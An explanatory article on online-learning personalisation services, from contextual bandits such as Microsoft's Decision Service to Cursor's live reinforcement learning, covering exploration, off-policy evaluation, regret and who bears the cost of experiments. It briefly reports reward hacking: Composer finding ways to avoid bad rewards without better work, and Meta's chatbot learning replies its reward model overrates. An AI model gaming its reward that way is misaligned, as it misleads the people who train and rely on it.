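# Cloud personalisation services that learn online from users: safety, reliability and oversight

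## What are these services, and who is involved?

Cloud personalisation services choose what to show each person on somebody else's website or app. A news site might use one to reorder its home page for each reader, and a shop might use one to decide which discount a visitor sees. The site sends a request over the internet and the service replies with a choice. Some of these services also learn online, meaning that people's responses change the choices the service makes later, sometimes within minutes.

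A shop might have four offers but room for only one at the top of its home page. When a visitor arrives, the shop's site sends the service a list of the offers, with a few facts about each (category, price, size of the discount) and about the visit (such as the device and what this visitor has looked at before). The service sends back the name of one offer and a reference number, and the site shows that offer. If the visitor buys, the site returns the reference number with a score of 1. If no report arrives within a set time, the service fills in a default score, such as 0. The service then adjusts its model, and the next visitor may see a different offer. Microsoft sold a service that worked almost exactly this way, called Azure Personalizer. In Microsoft's *How Personalizer works*, the request for a choice is the "Rank" call and the report of the score is the "Reward" call.

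Most of the field's vocabulary comes from that exchange. The context is the information the service has when it chooses. The action is the option it picks, and the reward is the number that scores the user's response. A policy is the rule that turns a context into an action. The baseline policy is the rule the shop would have followed without the service, perhaps showing whichever offer the marketing team had put first.

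The same approach is used outside shops. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, the Microsoft research system that came before Personalizer, and its use for news, technical support and failing servers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes using the same scheme to train a model that suggests code in Cursor, a code editor.

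| Product | Context | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN home page | Reader's location; for logged-in readers also demographics and topics clicked before | Which article goes on top | Click or no click |
| Technical support assistant | The dialogue so far | Which possible solution to point to | Negative if the customer asks for a human |
| Cloud machines that stop responding | Hardware, operating system, failure history | Minutes to wait before a reboot | Negative, in proportion to downtime |
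| Cursor's Tab suggestions | State of the user's code | A suggestion, or nothing | Positive if accepted, negative if rejected, zero if nothing appears |

Somebody has to write the last column, and what they write matters because a system can earn a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The shop in the example learns only how the visitor responded to the offer it showed. If the visitor ignored free shipping, the shop can't tell whether 10% off would have made the sale. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback and contrast it with image recognition, where the correct label is enough to score every possible answer. A service that always shows the option that currently looks best never collects evidence that another might be better. So these services explore, meaning they choose partly at random to learn about the other options. A carefully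 built service also records the probability with which it chose each action, called the logged probability. Engineers can then use the logs to estimate how a different policy would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation. The simplest estimator, inverse propensity scoring, divides each observed reward by the logged probability of the action taken.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. It is online when the trials are live use and the updated system soon serves the same users. A plain bandit, one of the simplest such methods, ignores the context and looks for the option that does best overall. A contextual bandit takes the situation into account when it picks an option, and observes the reward for that option only. Agarwal and Langford, writing for Microsoft Research in 2017, explained why contextual bandits were still much easier to apply than full reinforcement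 learning. A program that plays go makes many moves before the result is known, and then has to work out which moves mattered. A contextual bandit avoids that problem by assuming that the reward sums up everything relevant about the action, and that the action has no influence on the next situation. The second assumption seems reasonable when the next situation is a different visitor, but less so when the same reader comes back every morning to a page that the system arranged the day before.

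### Vendor, client and user

The vendor is the company that runs the learning service, the client is the business that builds it into a product, and the user is the person who uses that product. In the opening example the visitor is the user and the shop is the client.

The client supplies the list of actions, decides which facts to send as context, and sets the reward by its own business rules. It can also change the learning settings, which govern how the model trains and how much it explores. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology*, a new client started with default settings that "can yield moderate performance" and did significantly better after tuning. Yet Microsoft sold the service on the promise that clients needed no machine-learning expertise, so the client may well understand the system less than anyone else involved, even though it defines what counts as success.

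Users supply the feedback and are affected by the mistakes. In the data exchanged, each user is represented only by a few facts and a score. Microsoft trained each client's model only on that client's data, so the behaviour of one shop's visitors did not affect a rival's model. However, all of a client's users shared one model, so one visitor's purchase could change what another visitor saw next.

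Sometimes one company has two of these roles. MSN belongs to Microsoft and ran the Decision Service in its own cloud account, while the publisher Complex used a copy that Microsoft hosted. Cursor is both vendor and client, because it trains its model and sells the editor that contains it.

### Four things sold under one name

Terms like "AI personalisation" and "real-time" cover both products that learn from users' responses and products that ignore them. A product with a fixed model can still treat people differently because their contexts differ, but it applies the same rule until somebody replaces the model. Braze, which sells messaging software to marketers, offers both kinds under its BrazeAI label. Its "Braze Agents" use language models to write copy or route customers and, in the company's words, "don't learn from whether their output worked". Its "decisioning agents" do learn from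 outcomes.

Other products retrain on a schedule. Amazon Personalize, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is one of them, although it offers features that sound like online learning: exploration, "real-time personalization" and automatic updates every two hours. According to AWS's *Use case and recipe features*, the two-hourly update only adds new items to the recommendations, and "the model doesn't learn from your latest data". Learning from that data requires a full retraining, which AWS advises at least weekly. The real-time feature feeds a user's latest clicks into the existing model, which changes what the user sees within the session but doesn't change the model. Exploration can be set from 0 to 1, and a higher value brings in more items with little history or low apparent relevance. The default is 0.3 for most products that let the client adjust it.

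Adobe Journey Optimizer, a marketing product, has two learning models. Adobe's *Decisioning frequently asked questions* says that "auto-optimization" retrains roughly every six hours and "personalized optimization" every week. Auto-optimization is a non-contextual bandit. Adobe's *Auto-optimization models* explains that it selects the offers that perform best overall and does not rank them separately for each customer. Of the two models, only personalized optimization tailors offers to the customer. Both begin with pure exploration, so the first customers see offers at random.

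The Decision Service is the standard example of a contextual bandit that updates within minutes. On MSN, it waited ten minutes for a click and sent out a new model every five minutes. Microsoft first offered it to outside developers as the Custom Decision Service. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) records that this pilot became Azure Personalizer, where the client could choose how often the model updated.

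A contextual bandit need not be fast, though. Braze's decisioning agents also use contextual bandits, according to Braze's *Reinforcement learning*, but they run daily experiments, which suits email better than a home page. Clients using the self-service version must give at least 5% of their audience randomly chosen combinations of the same content, according to Braze's *Frequently asked questions*. These users are a kind of holdout group, kept off the learning system so that the client can measure its effect. The comparison measures the gain over random choice, which is a weaker baseline than a competent marketer's choices. Adobe, by contrast, argues that exploring and exploiting make a dedicated control group unnecessary. That may be right for finding the best offer, but a client still needs some comparison with its old way of choosing to know what the service adds.

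Since 2025, some language models have also been retrained on users' live responses. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. When Cursor described this work, it said most other language-model providers instead trained on static datasets or paid people to label examples, and gave users a new model every few months. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, extended Tab's training method to Composer, which edits code and runs commands on a programmer's instructions, with a new version as often as every five hours. A checkpoint is a saved version that the company can deploy or restore, and a rollback returns users to an earlier checkpoint.

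These models differ from bandits in the actions they can take, not in how quickly they update, since MSN's bandit updated far more often. A bandit picks from a list, and in Braze's self-service product the client supplies every subject line and image on it. Nobody can check in advance everything a code model might write.

Most of these services were still on sale at the end of 2026. The exception is Personalizer, which Microsoft had scheduled for retirement on 1 October. Amazon Personalize gained a new algorithm on 30 November 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for Amazon Personalize*, and in November 2026 it was not on *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of products it is shutting down. Adobe has marked its older auto-optimization page as legacy and now directs clients to a newer product, Decisioning, that offers both models. Braze sells its full-service tier, formerly OfferFit, alongside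 the self-service one. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). It renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Existing users kept the editor and their choice of other companies' models.

### The case for learning from live use

Businesses accept a system that keeps changing and makes some of its choices at random mainly because of non-stationarity. Users, content and the relation between them change over time, so what the system learned earlier becomes outdated. Agarwal and colleagues measured how quickly this happens on MSN. They trained a policy on one day's data, froze it, and tested it on the next two days. On the second day it earned 73% of the clicks that a policy trained on that day's own data would have earned, and on the third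 day it earned 46%. News is an extreme case, and a shop's catalogue presumably ages more slowly, but weekly retraining would clearly be far too infrequent for a news home page.

The production results are good, but each is relative to its own baseline. MSN ran an A/B test in which some readers saw the learned ordering and others saw the editors' ordering. The editors' ordering was a strong baseline, as it had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning on the same page. In the part of the page called the Slate, the Decision Service raised the click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click) by more than 25% over two weeks. In another part, the Panel, it raised the rate by 5.3%. MSN then made the system the default for all logged-in users in early 2016.

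Agarwal and Langford later announced that clicks on MSN.com had risen by 26%. That figure looks a lot like the result for the Slate, which gets a tenth of the Panel's traffic. If the two parts started from similar click rates, their reported gains combine to about 7%, which is still a large effect on a site with tens of millions of users.

Bad content can also win clicks easily, so MSN checked sessions per user and average session length as well. Both held steady or improved while clicks rose. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks were aligned with longer-term goals "in this case", and they are right to limit the claim. The finding rules out the most obvious failure, in which readers click more and then stop coming. But two weeks is a short time for readers to lose the habit of visiting, and both measures still count use of the site. If a reader came back just as often for worse articles,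 the change would not be visible in either measure.

Complex, with only about 35,000 events a day, gained more than 30% over its editors' choices. The daily gain ranged from 7% to 112%, so a short trial by a client of that size could greatly overstate or understate the benefit. TrackRevenue, which picks landing pages for advertisements inside apps, earned 18% more revenue than it did with a bandit that ignored context. The 18% therefore measures what context adds to a system that already learns, and is not comparable with the MSN and Complex figures. Agarwal and colleagues summarise their results inconsistently. Their abstract gives 25–30% for clicks, their introduction gives 14–25% for all the deployments, and the Panel's 5.3% falls outside both ranges.

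They also estimated a 19% cut in wasted time for Microsoft's own cloud machines, using logs rather than a live trial. The existing rule was always to wait ten minutes before giving up on an unresponsive machine, so the logs already showed what any shorter wait would have done. The logs of a shop or a news site do not show what would have happened if it had made a different choice.

Cursor's baseline was its own previous model. The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. The gains for Composer were smaller. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. All of these figures, from MSN's to Cursor's, come from the companies that built the systems.

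## How does the service learn from each response?

Agarwal and colleagues describe the learning process as a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. Suppose a news site has three articles, A, B and C, that could go at the top of its page, and the current model predicts that A will get the most clicks. In the explore step, the service usually picks A but sometimes picks at random. In the log step, it records the context, the article it picked, the probability of that pick and the reward, when it arrives. In the learn step, it uses these records to adjust its model. In the deploy step, it sends the new model to the computers that answer readers' requests, and the next visit starts the loop again.

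The simplest way to explore is epsilon-greedy choice. Epsilon is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. With probability epsilon, the service picks uniformly at random from all the options. The rest of the time it follows a default policy, which can be its current best model or the client's baseline. If epsilon is 0.3, the random picks give each of the three articles a probability of 0.1. A gets another 0.7 because the default policy picks it, so the service shows A with probability 0.8, and B and C with probability 0.1 each. Microsoft's published sample settings for Personalizer used an epsilon of 0.2.

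This method is crude because it gives an article that thousands of readers have ignored as many random showings as one that nobody has seen. Agarwal and colleagues note that uniform random picks are not the most efficient, and the Decision Service also offered more efficient methods.

### Why the log needs the probability

The log is a biased sample because readers can click only on what the service selected for them. According to *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, the developers' announcement of the system, online learners that ignore this bias fail "near-universally". They may learn to predict clicks on what the site already shows very well without learning what it should show.

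Suppose the news site wants to estimate the click rate it would get by always showing B. Over 1,000 visits, the service showed B with probability 0.1, so B appeared on 100 of them, and it got 8 clicks. Because B had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, each visit that showed it counts as ten. The site therefore divides the 8 clicks by 0.1 to get 80, then divides by all 1,000 visits to get an estimated click rate of 8%.

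This is inverse propensity scoring ("propensity" is the statistician's word for the probability of receiving a treatment). For any policy π, the formula is:

estimate(π) = (1/N) × Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} × rₜ / pₜ

N is the number of logged visits. For visit t, xₜ is the context, aₜ the action the service took, rₜ the reward and pₜ the logged probability. The term in curly brackets equals 1 if π would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise, so visits where π would have acted differently add nothing to the sum. The estimate is right on average. If showing B on a visit would earn reward r, that visit adds r/p to the sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is p × r/p = r.

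In the example, dividing 8 clicks by 100 showings gives the same 8%. The logged probability matters once the service treats readers differently. Suppose B is a football story and half of the 1,000 readers follow football. The service shows B to fans with probability 0.9 and to everyone else with probability 0.1. If 20% of fans and 2% of the others would click on it, B appears to about 450 fans and gets 90 clicks, and to about 50 other readers and gets 1. The raw click rate is 91 out of 500, or 18%, but only 11% would click if the site showed B to everybody. Inverse propensity scoring gives the correct rate, (90 / 0.9 + 1 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.11. The correction works only if the logged probability belongs to the article the reader actually saw, so it can fail if an editor swaps the article after the service has chosen one.

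The method becomes imprecise when the probabilities are small. Chance could easily have produced 5 or 11 clicks instead of 8, and the estimate would then have been 5% or 11%. If the service had shown B with probability 0.01, each click would have counted as 100. If it had never shown B, the log would contain no evidence about B.

Random choices give the site a log that it can use to assess untried policies. An A/B test needs separate traffic for each policy, so the data required grow in proportion to the number of policies. With logged exploration, they grow only with the logarithm of that number. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. That comparison comes from mathematical bounds on the error, not from an experiment, but logged exploration has also helped in practice. Complex began with epsilon-greedy choice, and the researchers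 then used its logs to find a better exploration method, learning rate and set of features without running another live test. Personalizer could similarly search past logs for better learning settings, which the client could then apply immediately.

The test of a frozen MSN policy, described earlier, also used logged data, so no reader had to see a stale home page. The policy's rapid decline is a reason for caution about estimates from logs, which predict future performance only while readers and articles stay much the same. On a news site, that may be less than a day.

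Microsoft Research estimated Xbox users' engagement from two weeks of data in June 2018, then ran the system live for two weeks in November. The live system raised the click rate by 60% over random choice. Microsoft Research does not give the earlier estimate, so the pilot does not show how closely it matched the live result.

### The loop on MSN

MSN set epsilon to 33%, and its editors typically supplied tens of articles. If there were 20, the top-ranked article would appear 69% of the time and each of the others 1.65% of the time. Editors had already approved every article, but a random pick could still give a reader something less interesting.

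The service held every record for the full ten-minute wait, even when the reader clicked early. Otherwise, articles that attract fast clicks, such as clickbait, would look better than they are until the slower results came in. New models came five minutes apart, so a reader's click began to affect other readers roughly ten to fifteen minutes after the article appeared. Most of that delay was deliberate. With the waits cut to a minimum, the system could turn one response into a new policy in about seven seconds.

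The service used a simple model that gave a weight to each feature of the reader and the article, and these weights determined each article's score. A click on one football story could therefore raise the scores of other football stories for similar readers, including ones that nobody had clicked on yet. The service learned from the most prominent slot in each part of the page and used the resulting policy to fill the other slots.

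Many online learning methods make smaller adjustments as data accumulate. That suits a problem that stays the same, but on a news site it would make the model slow to adapt when readers' interests changed. MSN therefore reset the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) every day, and Complex kept its rate constant.

Agarwal and colleagues replayed one day of MSN data to see how quickly a policy improves. By their estimates, the learned policy overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, or about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. It finished the day 42% ahead. Complex would have needed almost two days to collect that many interactions, by which time much of the news would be old. A small client may therefore benefit less than a large one from the same service, because its policy improves too slowly.

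### How Cursor's Tab model learns

A language model that writes code can explore by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. The same code can therefore lead to different suggestions, most of them at least plausible. Epsilon-greedy choice would not work for such a model, because text picked uniformly at random would be gibberish.

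Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. For each suggestion that a programmer saw, the training program works out which small change to the parameters would make that suggestion more probable. It multiplies the change by the reward and then averages over many suggestions:

parameter change ∝ average of [reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code)]

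Here π(suggestion | code) is the probability that the model gives to the suggestion, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

In an example from Jackson and colleagues, the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore gains 0.15 on average when the chance of acceptance is 40%, and loses 0.15 when it is 10%. A model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, even though nobody has programmed that rule or asked the model to estimate the chance.

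The same arithmetic works for any threshold. To require at least a 40% chance of acceptance, Cursor could set the reward at 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. Choosing these rewards means deciding how many unwanted suggestions a programmer should put up with for each useful one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

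GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had earlier handled the problem with a filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that it used a small separate model with 11 inputs and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the main model to stop producing bad suggestions in the first place, which lets the decision draw on everything the large model has learned about code. The drawback is that when the model makes no suggestion, it gets a reward of 0 and nobody finds out whether the programmer would have liked one. If it makes too few suggestions in some situation, it will collect little evidence that could correct the mistake.

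The average in the formula has to be over suggestions from the current model, but after each update, the existing data come from the previous one. Researchers call data from the current model "on-policy" and data from any other model "off-policy". Jackson and colleagues say that the method works only with on-policy data. This is slightly overstated, because Cursor could in principle reweight old suggestions by how much more or less likely they have become, much as inverse propensity scoring does. But a suggestion consists of many tokens, and the changes in their probabilities multiply. If an update makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the whole suggestion becomes about 117 times more likely (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117), and a few such examples can outweigh all the others.

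Cursor therefore deploys each new version to users and collects their responses before it takes the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Users of ordinary software receive a version after it is finished, but here their use of each unfinished version helps Cursor make the next one. The approach needs a lot of traffic. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or around 30 million per round, which is far more than most clients of a personalisation service would see in a year.

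This produced the model described earlier, which interrupts programmers less often. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), a guide from the open-source training project RLinf, calls Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service. MSN had already done that with a bandit algorithm in 2016, so the claim can only be right for language models.

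### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer carries out whole tasks, so its training starts in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the training program runs several attempts by the model at a coding problem in a copy of the Cursor environment, then updates the model according to how good the solutions were. Even in simulation, Cursor's research team tries to keep the data nearly on-policy, and the computers running the attempts can load new parameters partway through one.

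The main reason Jackson and colleagues give for adding live training is that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but not the person giving the instructions. However, feedback in live use is again partial, because a real programmer normally sees only one attempt at a task. In a simulation, the model can try the same task several times, and the training program can compare the results.

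Cursor starts each live cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It converts users' responses into rewards and uses these to calculate new values for all the model's parameters. The signal is noisy because a programmer may discard a good edit after a change of plan, or keep a bad one without noticing the mistake, so Cursor needs large batches.

Cursor then runs automated tests on the new version before any user sees it, because an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways. One of these tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

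Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5. It produced slightly more lasting edits and slightly fewer dissatisfied messages, as already mentioned, and the model's response time fell by 10.3%. The researchers give no margins of error, and faster answers may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. During training, the model also found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, which Cursor had to correct.

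It is unclear how much Cursor relies on this loop for its newer models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) credits the improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, and does not mention live responses. Jackson and colleagues planned to extend the live method, and were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. They expected feedback to become less frequent but clearer as the model took on longer jobs, because users would be judging a finished result.

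### Learning from users without a live loop

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, argues that a company gives up performance indefinitely if it largely ignores the feedback its deployed system receives. But a company can use that feedback without releasing a new model every few hours.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used feedback from users to train its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can put a heart on a reply, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. Meta trained a separate model on a million past replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the training program updated it on the one that scored best. A training run took one or two days on 256 processors,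 and Meta tested the finished models on users afterwards.

A prediction model gets around partial feedback because it can score replies that no user has seen. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But Meta had not trained those versions to raise their predicted scores. A chatbot trained on the predictions can learn to give replies that the model scores too highly, and Han and colleagues saw signs of this in their most heavily trained version.

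In a live test, a small weight on the predictions raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, while the models' helpfulness scores fell by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, and the helpfulness scores fell by 16%. The starting rate was about 0.1%, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

Users' responses had an even less direct role in training Copilot's newest editing model. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the training program used stored examples, and another language model judged whether each output was acceptable. Users' responses then helped Microsoft choose between finished candidate models. In the first phase, Microsoft put 14 of them through four rounds of A/B tests.

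The second-phase model, together with changes to the editor, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10%, but the result was not statistically significant after Microsoft corrected for multiple comparisons. In another experiment, Microsoft did not change the model but stopped the editor from showing suggestions again after the programmer had ignored them, which cut dismissals by 22%. Better product design can evidently achieve some of what online learning can.

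Tencent Cloud's method gets more information from each response. When a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, the service learns only about that suggestion, but the code the programmer eventually writes shows what the suggestion should have been. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks the gap between the text before the cursor and the text after it. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever now fills the gap as the right answer. A second language model trims it to the length of a sensible suggestion, and the system trains on the result. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Bandits have no comparable source of information, because shoppers who ignore an offer don't usually specify a better one.

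### Learning from what users say

A reward reduces a whole conversation to one number, so several groups have tried to learn directly from users' words. If a chatbot writes a long answer and the user replies "shorter, please", the reply shows both that the user was dissatisfied and why. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on such replies. The training program shows the model the user's reply and checks how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer. It then trains the model to behave as if it had seen the reply in advance. The method improved performance on standard tests, but the conversations came from an existing collection, not a live service.

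Composer 2.5 learned partly in a similar way, with hints that Cursor inserted where the model made a mistake. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, the hint listed the available tools. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that comes closer to learning during use. It trains a personal assistant on its user's corrections and repeated questions, and the training runs in a separate process so that the assistant can keep working.

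Trajectory, a start-up, wants to sell this kind of learning to other businesses, which would make it a vendor like Microsoft or Braze. Its early clients include the legal software company Harvey and the customer-support software company Decagon. According to AI Engineer, clients control which data Trajectory trains on and approve each update before release. In a talk covered by AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), chief executive Ronak Malde said that the basic method became unstable on tasks with 50 to 100 steps, and that models filled their output with words like "wait" and "but" as they kept reconsidering. Trajectory found ways to reduce the problem, but it still trains in batches, which Malde calls "pseudo-continual" learning. MediaPost reports that the company updates its models weekly and hopes eventually to update them hourly or after every interaction.

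## What does exploration cost users?

When a service explores, some users get an option that it expects to do less well than another. Researchers measure the loss as regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would have earned and the reward that the system's own choices earned. For T visits:

regret(T) = Σ [r(xₜ, a*ₜ) − r(xₜ, aₜ)]

Here r is the expected reward, aₜ is the action the service took on visit t, and a*ₜ is the best action available on that visit.

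Suppose a shop gets 1,000,000 visits and sets epsilon at 10%, so the service picks an offer at random on 100,000 of them. Visitors click on the best offer 6% of the time and on the average offer 4% of the time. The shop therefore loses about 2,000 clicks by exploring, or about 3% of the 60,000 it would otherwise have had. This assumes that the service already knows which offer is best. While it is still finding out, wrong choices on the other 900,000 visits add to the regret.

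Regret is a demanding measure because it compares the service with the best policy, which nobody has at the start. If the old page always showed the marketing team's favourite offer, and that offer gets clicks 5% of the time, the page would have earned 50,000 clicks, compared with 58,000 for the exploring service. Users as a group can be better off than before, even though exploration gives some of them a worse offer.

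If epsilon stays at 10%, the service will lose another 2,000 clicks over the next million visits. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) say in *Conservative Bandits* that a system is failing to learn unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of visits. With good algorithms, regret grows in proportion to the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many visits produce only ten times the regret. But that standard suits a problem that stays the same. On MSN, a frozen policy lost about a quarter of its clicks by the second day, so a service that stopped exploring would soon be out of date.

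### What a count of lost clicks leaves out

Regret depends only on the reward, so it is the same whether a news page loses 2,000 clicks or a clinic testing appointment reminders loses 2,000 bookings. The lost clicks are a trivial inconvenience, but the lost bookings mean that 2,000 people who would have booked an appointment did not.

Exploration is worse for users when the page offers loans, because it can harm people whom the system counts as successes. Suppose the reward is an application, and 4% of the 100,000 visitors who see a randomly chosen loan apply. Some of those 4,000 people would have been better off with a different loan or none, and may be paying for the mistake for years. The regret figure includes the 2,000 applications the lender missed but not the harm to people who applied.

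When a service experiments with prices, a loss to the user can even raise the reward. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (December 2025) describes an investigation, with Consumer Reports and another advocacy group, into price experiments on the grocery delivery service Instacart. Shoppers saw five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79, for the same dozen eggs from one Washington supermarket, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Nearly three-quarters of the grocery items in the investigation had more than one price. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that the largest gap was 23%.

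Instacart described these as random tests that it ran for retailers, not as a system that set each shopper's price. But a bandit that set prices would also have to show different people different prices to learn. If its reward were revenue, it would earn a higher reward when a shopper paid 80 cents more than a neighbour for the same eggs.

Experiments can also affect people's livelihoods. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub cites Tim Weiss's argument that platforms' experiments have had real consequences for gig workers who look for jobs through them. A worker who sees worse listings for a week may lose income, but a reward that counts clicks on listings would barely change.

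### Who bears the cost

Most of the benefit of exploration goes to later users. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current user, who would prefer the option that looks best now. People who return every day share in the benefit of what the system learns, but someone who visits a lender's site only once does not.

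Adobe's initial phase of 100% exploration disadvantages the first visitors most. By default, Adobe builds a personalised model for an offer only after at least 1,000 showings and 50 conversions (clicks, orders or whatever else the client counts). A client with ten offers therefore needs at least 10,000 showings before every offer has a model. If all of these were random, the client would lose 200 clicks, based on the figures in the shop example. That is a small loss for the client, but nobody in the initial phase gets an offer chosen to suit them. Each offer the client adds later creates a new group of early users, because both of Adobe's models try it out on live visitors.

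Ethical concerns about this arrangement are roughly as old as the commercial services. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, applied three principles from research ethics to systems that experiment automatically. Respect for persons requires operators to protect users' autonomy, beneficence requires them to minimise risk, and justice requires them to distribute the risk fairly. Bird and colleagues argued that the risks specific to these systems had received too little attention, although companies were already trying the systems on a massive scale. They also argued that some common safeguards might not work on such systems.

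Some safeguards are harder to apply to a bandit than to an ordinary A/B test. In an A/B test, somebody chooses two versions, decides how many people will see each, and sets an end date, so a reviewer can look at the plan before it starts. A bandit keeps changing who sees what, takes on new options as the client adds them, and may never stop. A reviewer can approve its list of options and its rules for exploring, but can't know in advance how the experiment will treat any particular group.

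Raghavan and colleagues studied this last problem mathematically, asking whether the presence of a large group can make a service worse for a small one, even when a single policy would be best for everybody.

In their example, a service gives driving directions to people who must cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them can use either. The service has a choice to make only for these people, who are one in 400 of all users. It uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to its estimate for each option. The bonus is larger for options with less data, so the algorithm tends to try them.

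When everyone uses the service, data about the top bridge accumulate quickly, and LinUCB tends to send people who can use either bridge across the bottom one to collect more data about it. If the service had only minority users, most of its data would concern the bottom bridge, and it would tend to send those same people across the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster.

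Raghavan and colleagues prove that a better algorithm can't remove the problem. LinUCB keeps the minority's expected regret below a fixed amount if it serves only the minority when the top bridge is faster, or everyone when the bottom bridge is faster. But if the two cases are equally likely, every algorithm's expected minority regret grows at least in proportion to √T. So no algorithm can come within a fixed multiple of the better of LinUCB's two results in both cases.

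The proof is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is important. It makes the bridges hard to tell apart by setting the difference between their rewards at 1/√T, which is 0.001 over a million visits. About 2,500 of those visitors would have a choice of bridge. If the service sent them all over the worse bridge, they would lose a total reward worth 2.5 clicks. A bigger difference would lose more reward per trip, but the service would also detect it sooner.

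Simpler methods can produce larger inequalities. Epsilon-greedy choice gives every user the same chance of a random option, but a random option is worse for some users than for others. Suppose a food shop has mostly meat offers, and its vegetarian customers click on their best offer 6% of the time and on the average offer 1% of the time. Each random pick lowers their chance of clicking by 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for the average customer in the earlier example.

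### The case for exploring

A service that never explores has drawbacks for users too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a closed feedback loop in which users respond only to what the system shows them, and the system learns from those responses to show more of the same. If the first few readers ignore a new article, a service that always picks the current favourite may never show the new one again. If those readers all came from one group, people in other groups may miss an article they would have liked.

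Sometimes, though, users differ enough that a service can collect data on different options without deliberately exploring. A greedy service (one that always picks the option with the highest predicted reward) might show a tent to visitors who look like hikers and an umbrella to visitors who look like commuters. It then collects data on both offers without giving anyone an offer with a lower predicted reward for the benefit of others.

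*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani and Bayati, 2017) studies a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best. It proves that with two options and contexts that vary enough (covariate diversity), the algorithm's regret grows as slowly as any algorithm can achieve. The paper also proposes Greedy-First, which starts greedily and uses the observed contexts and rewards to decide whether to explore. In simulations, Greedy-First explored less and performed better than standard bandit algorithms.

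Raghavan and colleagues prove a related result for any number of options, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the features and that the contexts contain some random variation. They show that a greedy algorithm that learns in batches does almost as well as the best possible algorithm, and that the harm a majority can do to a minority practically disappears. Without that variation, a greedy algorithm can settle on a bad option permanently.

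Relying on these results would be risky for a news site. They assume that visitors keep coming from the same population and that the relation between features and rewards stays fixed, but on MSN that relation changed within a day. A greedy service also shows each visitor only the option it predicts is best. This spares the client's users some bad choices, but the client loses an easy way to check for better ones, because the log contains no evidence about a policy that would have chosen differently.

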